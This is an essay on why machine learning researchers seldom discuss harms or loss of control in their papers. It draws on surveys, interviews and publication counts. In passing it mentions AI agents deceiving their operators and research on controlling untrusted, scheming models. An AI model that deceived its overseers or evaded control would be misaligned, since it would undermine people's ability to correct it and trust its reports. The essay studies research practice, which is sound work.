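Researchers as a group don't consider the risks of AI small. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. One question asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The median was 5 percent for three of the question's four versions and 10 percent for the other, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Depending on the version, between 37.8 and 51.4 percent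 of respondents put the chance at 10 percent or more, as *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports.

More recent expert panels also expect large harms. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks in late 2025 and gave 18 of them a more than 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 under business as usual. A catastrophe meant something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert in mid-2026 saw a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Neither panel was a sample of paper authors, and experts who join such panels may worry more than most.

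In a summer 2024 survey of 4,260 AI researchers, by contrast, only about 3 percent raised existential risk, according to Responsible AI UK's summary, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* Malicious use was raised by 11 percent, misuse by 10 percent, misinformation by 9 percent and jobs by 7 percent. A larger group, whose size the summary doesn't give, worried about controlling or aligning future AI. The listing of "malicious use" and "misuse" as separate concerns suggests that people answered in their own words. If so, the two surveys are compatible, because someone can put the chance of extinction at 5 percent when asked and still not bring it up unprompted. An impact statement is similar to an open survey question, since no conference asks authors about loss of control.

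Researchers can also worry about AI in general and consider their own paper harmless. This is reasonable for many papers, but a paper's small share of the total risk isn't enough to justify it. Suppose AI had a 5 percent chance of killing all 8 billion people and 100,000 papers contributed equally to that risk. Each paper's share would be 4,000 expected deaths. Real papers don't contribute equally, and some reduce the danger, so 4,000 isn't an estimate for any of them. But an author who accepts the 5 percent figure needs a reason to think their own paper contributes far less than the average.

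### Society may seem outside a scientist's task

Researchers who leave social consequences out of their papers can appeal to the value-free ideal, an old position in the philosophy of science that moral and political values should play no part in judging whether evidence supports a claim. A chemist who wants farmers to have a pesticide violates the ideal if she lets that wish influence her judgment that it is safe, even if she turns out to be right. The ideal is attractive because it lets readers trust a measurement without sharing the politics of the person who made it. A machine learning researcher might similarly argue that a paper should establish that a training method is 30 percent faster and leave voters, companies and lawmakers to decide what to do about it.

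The ideal of value-free science still allows values to influence which questions scientists study, how they treat their subjects and what people do with the results. So even a firm believer in it can be expected to have a moral view on whether to develop or publish a dangerous method.

The philosopher Heather Douglas criticizes the ideal of value-free science in a 2009 book, arguing that values belong even in the judgment of evidence. Evidence never makes a claim certain, so scientists have to decide when they have enough, and they can err by accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one. Philosophers call the chance of such errors inductive risk. Douglas argues that how much evidence to demand should depend on how bad each error would be.

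A simple calculation illustrates the point. Let *p* be the probability that a claim is true, *A* the cost of accepting it if it is false, and *R* the cost of rejecting it if it is true. Accepting the claim has the lower expected cost when

(1 − *p*)*A* < *pR*, that is, when *p* > *A* / (*A* + *R*).

If wrongly accepting the claim that an AI agent is safe to release would be 99 times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, researchers need to be more than 99 percent sure of the claim before accepting it. If the two errors were equally bad, more than 50 percent would be enough. Experiments alone can't determine that ratio, because it depends on how much the researchers care about each kind of harm.

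Douglas argues that scientists' values can raise or lower the amount of evidence they require for a claim, but that liking a claim is no substitute for evidence. She also argues that scientists have the same duty as everyone else to avoid recklessness and negligence. If they were excused from thinking about consequences, someone else would have to supervise their decisions, and they would lose much of their freedom.

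Defenders of the ideal reply that scientists can report a probability and let others decide whether it is high enough. This works well for the error rate of a speech recognizer but less well for a statement that researchers found no harmful behavior, because they had already decided how hard to look and whether to count an ambiguous answer from the model as harmful.

Few researchers openly say that their work's effects on society are not their concern. *Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation* (van Miltenburg, 2025) reports a survey of 23 researchers in that field, two of whom rejected the question about harm. One called the question "ridiculous" and compared the technology to matches, a hammer and a kitchen sink. All 20 researchers interviewed by Do and colleagues said that scientists have a responsibility to consider unintended consequences, although three knew of colleagues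 who disregarded them. The interviewees may have given the answer that sounded best, particularly because the interviewers were studying ethics.

If the value-free ideal were the main reason authors leave out harms, they would leave out benefits to society too. Most of the influential older papers that Birhane and colleagues studied omitted both. But more than a third of the NeurIPS 2021 impact statements that Liu and colleagues read described benefits, although the conference had asked authors to focus on harm. Authors who promise better medicine have already gone beyond their measurements, so they can't consistently cite the value-free ideal as a reason not to mention surveillance.

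### They may not know how to look ahead

A doctoral student who knows how to train a neural network may know nothing about fraud, labor markets or military procurement. If this lack of knowledge is the main obstacle to writing good impact statements, authors will probably find them hard to write, ask for help and write better ones when they get it.

In *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, Abuhamad and Rheault (2020) surveyed researchers about how they had handled the first NeurIPS broader impact requirement. The anonymous survey, shared through email lists, Slack channels and social media, received 50 responses, 37 of them from people who had submitted a paper. Most of those 37 had spent under two hours on the statement and sought no outside help. Some respondents felt unqualified, and 92 percent said that examples would have helped them most. Yet almost half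 of the submitters hadn't found the task challenging, and 43.2 percent were confident or very confident that their statement met the requirement. These percentages are rough because the sample was small and self-selected.

People can find a task easy because they have misunderstood it. For *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers*, Deng, Barocas and Vaughan (2025) interviewed 25 researchers from 12 technology companies. All but two, including people who worked on responsible AI, confused the effects of research on society with research integrity or the welfare of human subjects. One researcher, asked how the team had assessed harm to society, described protecting the privacy of study participants. Some of the academics Do and colleagues interviewed likewise trusted their ethics board to catch harms outside its remit.

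A little guidance can persuade researchers to assess the risks of their work. Two of the industry researchers initially saw no need to. One was a computational biologist who thought of bioweapons but assumed the government would notice anybody who tried to make them. The other worked in financial technology and relied on the company's lawyers and security engineers. After Deng and colleagues took them through a form with questions about users and possible harms, both thought of ways people could accidentally misuse their research and agreed that this was worth assessing.

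Researchers also can't foresee every problem. One academic team released a demo of a language system, expecting few people to try it, and received over a million inputs that exposed its faults. But researchers don't use all the help that exists. None of the 20 academics had tried the card sets designers have made for brainstorming about technology's effects. Students told Do and colleagues that they relied on their advisers to spot problems, while several professors assumed that ethics courses had prepared their students, so part of the ignorance comes from nobody taking responsibility for finding out.

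### Reviewers and employers may reward other things

Even a researcher who knows of a danger and cares about it may spend a spare day on another experiment rather than on the impact statement, because the experiment is more likely to get the paper accepted. More than 75 percent of the submitters surveyed by Abuhamad and Rheault believed reviewers hadn't considered their statements at all. One respondent wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels," and another admitted to not being "particularly rigorous about it."

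Academics told Do and colleagues about the same pressure. One professor complained that machine learning researchers can start a project and have a paper written three months later. Others said that universities count publications, and that grant applicants describe the effects of their work positively because they want the money. This explanation also fits the authors who made concessions to ICLR reviewers and dropped those concessions once the reviewers no longer had a say.

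In industry, the pressure can come from a manager. A junior researcher told Deng and colleagues about working on face-swapping software for images. The researcher had thought about misuse, especially by users under 18, but kept quiet so as not to be "a buzz killer" when the manager was enthusiastic. Another said that layoffs of AI ethics researchers had discouraged colleagues from raising harms with their managers. Sixteen of the 25 participants said they start thinking about the impact statement only when the paper deadline is close.

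Researchers may also gain by making their results sound important. *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style* describes an attempt to measure how strongly papers word their claims, separately from the quality of their results, using the abstracts of 8,485 ICLR submissions. For each paper, an AI model read the methods and results and wrote 30 new abstracts in the styles of different characters, some cautious and some visionary. A model then compared the real abstract with each of the 30 and chose the one in each pair that made stronger claims.

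The researchers turned these choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which is also used to rank chess players. It gives each abstract a strength π and sets the probability that abstract *a* beats abstract *b* at

P(*a* beats *b*) = π*ₐ* / (π*ₐ* + π*_b*).

The score is the logarithm of π, so an abstract that scores one unit higher than another should win about 73 percent of the time. When people judged a sample of the same pairs, their majority choice matched the model's in 88.4 percent of cases.

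Scores had almost no correlation with reviewers' ratings (−0.015), but they did predict attention after publication. Among papers with similar ratings from the same subfield and year, each extra unit of score was associated with about 25 more citations and with more mentions in news, blogs and social media. One extra point in the average reviewer rating was associated with about 89 more citations.

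These results count against a simple version of the explanation, that reviewers reward hype and punish modesty. The definition of a weak style includes emphasizing limitations and uncertainty, so authors can apparently do this in an abstract without lowering their ratings. Readers may reward bolder papers later by citing and sharing them, but those papers may also get more citations because they contain more important ideas that the ratings missed. The study didn't measure what happens when authors admit that their work could do harm.

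### Safety may have become someone else's specialty

A researcher who designs faster optimizers doesn't usually study how to stop an AI agent from deceiving its operators. Specialists understand that problem better, so it can be sensible to leave it to them. This explanation for leaving safety to others became more plausible as the number of specialists grew.

For *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) worked with Serena Oduro to classify 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. They used AI models to sort the papers by title and abstract. For *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched for keywords in papers from NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and the main language-processing conferences.

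| Count | What it includes as safety | First year | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silva | Aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems | 34 papers, 0.5% (2020) | 1,282 papers, 6.4% |
| Chalkidis and Søgaard | A broader range, including hate speech, misinformation and factual errors | About 600 papers, 9% (2022) | Over 2,000 papers, about 12% |

Both counts show growth, but how much depends heavily on the definition. Under Silva's narrower definition, safety papers overtook AI ethics papers in 2025. Nearly all the safety papers (97.1 percent) appeared at the general machine learning and language conferences, where capabilities researchers also publish. The safety specialists therefore aren't hard to find, though the two groups may not read each other's papers.

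The growth of the specialty may help to keep authors silent now, but it can't have caused their initial silence. In 2020, when only 1 paper in 200 was about safety in this sense, loss of control was already missing from the main themes of NeurIPS impact statements.

Authors may also be wrong about what the specialists cover. Of the 2,182 safety papers that Silva identified, only 28 were mainly about controlling untrusted models, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. That figure understates the attention to loss of control, because much of the work on interpreting models and training them to follow human intentions is relevant to it. Specialists also publish outside conferences, in company reports and on web forums. Still, an author should check before assuming that a large field is already studying how to control a particular kind of agent.

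Specialists have their own incentives. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest that specialists favor harms that are easy to detect and quick to publish on, such as offensive text, over harms that develop slowly. They present this as an impression rather than a finding.

The word "safety" may also put some researchers off. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 safety papers in *AI Safety for Everyone* and found that the largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, an ordinary engineering problem. They worry that presenting safety as mainly about existential risk may drive away researchers who doubt that risk but care about other dangers. A capabilities researcher could leave the subject to a community whose views seem foreign, even though much of its work resembles quality control.

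### Whether silence shows indifference

The interviews by Do and colleagues are good evidence that researchers can care about harm and still do little about it. All 20 researchers called unintended consequences an important subject, but none looked for them as a regular part of their research. Ten admitted that they didn't spend enough time on the subject, and another four said they spent none.

Yet 13 of them could describe a time when an unintended consequence changed a later decision. Some adjusted the project or consulted an expert, and three ended a project or gave up an idea. In one case, an adviser turned down a student's idea because people could use it to cause harm. Abandoned projects and rejected ideas produce no capabilities papers, so a sample of published papers leaves out some of the clearest cases of researchers acting on a safety objection and makes the field look more indifferent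 than it is.

Other researchers learn about a harm too late to put it in the paper. Two interviewees discovered unintended consequences after publication and wanted to add a note, but found no way to do so without retracting the paper or producing substantial new results.

Researchers can also hold strong views that never reach a paper. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest internal models, and that some insiders think training of new models should stop. Some feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. OpenAI responded that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if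 doing so hurt the company.

Mills doesn't identify the people who shared their fears, and they may not be the ones who write capabilities papers. They were also discussing unreleased models, which a paper on a training method might not mention in order to keep them secret. Mills's report shows that private concern and published text can differ within one company, but not that any individual hides a belief when writing a paper. Some of the concern is also public but appears outside the impact statements in conference papers. In September, Anthropic's alignment lead wrote on X that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".

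The right remedy depends heavily on whether a technology's inventors were indifferent or just busy, though the difference matters little to the people the technology harms. Concerned researchers may need only time, help or protection from an angry manager.

### Telling the explanations apart

Nobody has yet compared the five explanations in a single study. The table gives a possible test for each.

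| Possible main cause | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Authors judge the risk small | With researchers' consent, link their survey answers to their papers | Those who expect more harm write more about it |
| Society seems outside their task | Compare how authors treat benefits and harms in the same paper | They leave out both |
| They lack knowledge | Give a random group of authors worked examples and an hour with a specialist | These authors describe harms more specifically |
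| They respond to rewards | Tell a random group that reviewers will score the statement | These authors write more specifically, even without help |
| They leave safety to specialists | Ask authors who is handling the risk, and compare subfields with many and few safety researchers | Authors name specialists, and write less where there are more of them |

The comparison of benefits and harms can also reveal the effect of rewards, because an author who wants attention has a reason to mention only the benefits. The survey test may miss some of the effect of researchers' beliefs, because those who expect the most harm may have left capabilities work.

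A conference could test help and reward together by randomly assigning authors to four groups that receive help, a scored statement, both or neither. It would need to keep each research team in one group, since colleagues talk to one another. Suppose that 20 percent of authors normally describe a specific harm. If coders read 500 statements from each group without knowing which group each came from, they would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting a seven-percentage-point difference between two groups.

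This experiment wouldn't detect pressure from employers, because a company can remove a sentence before its researchers submit the paper. Someone could study that pressure by following researchers who move between companies and universities and comparing what they write about similar methods before and after the move. If a researcher becomes much franker after leaving a company, a lack of knowledge probably doesn't explain the earlier silence.
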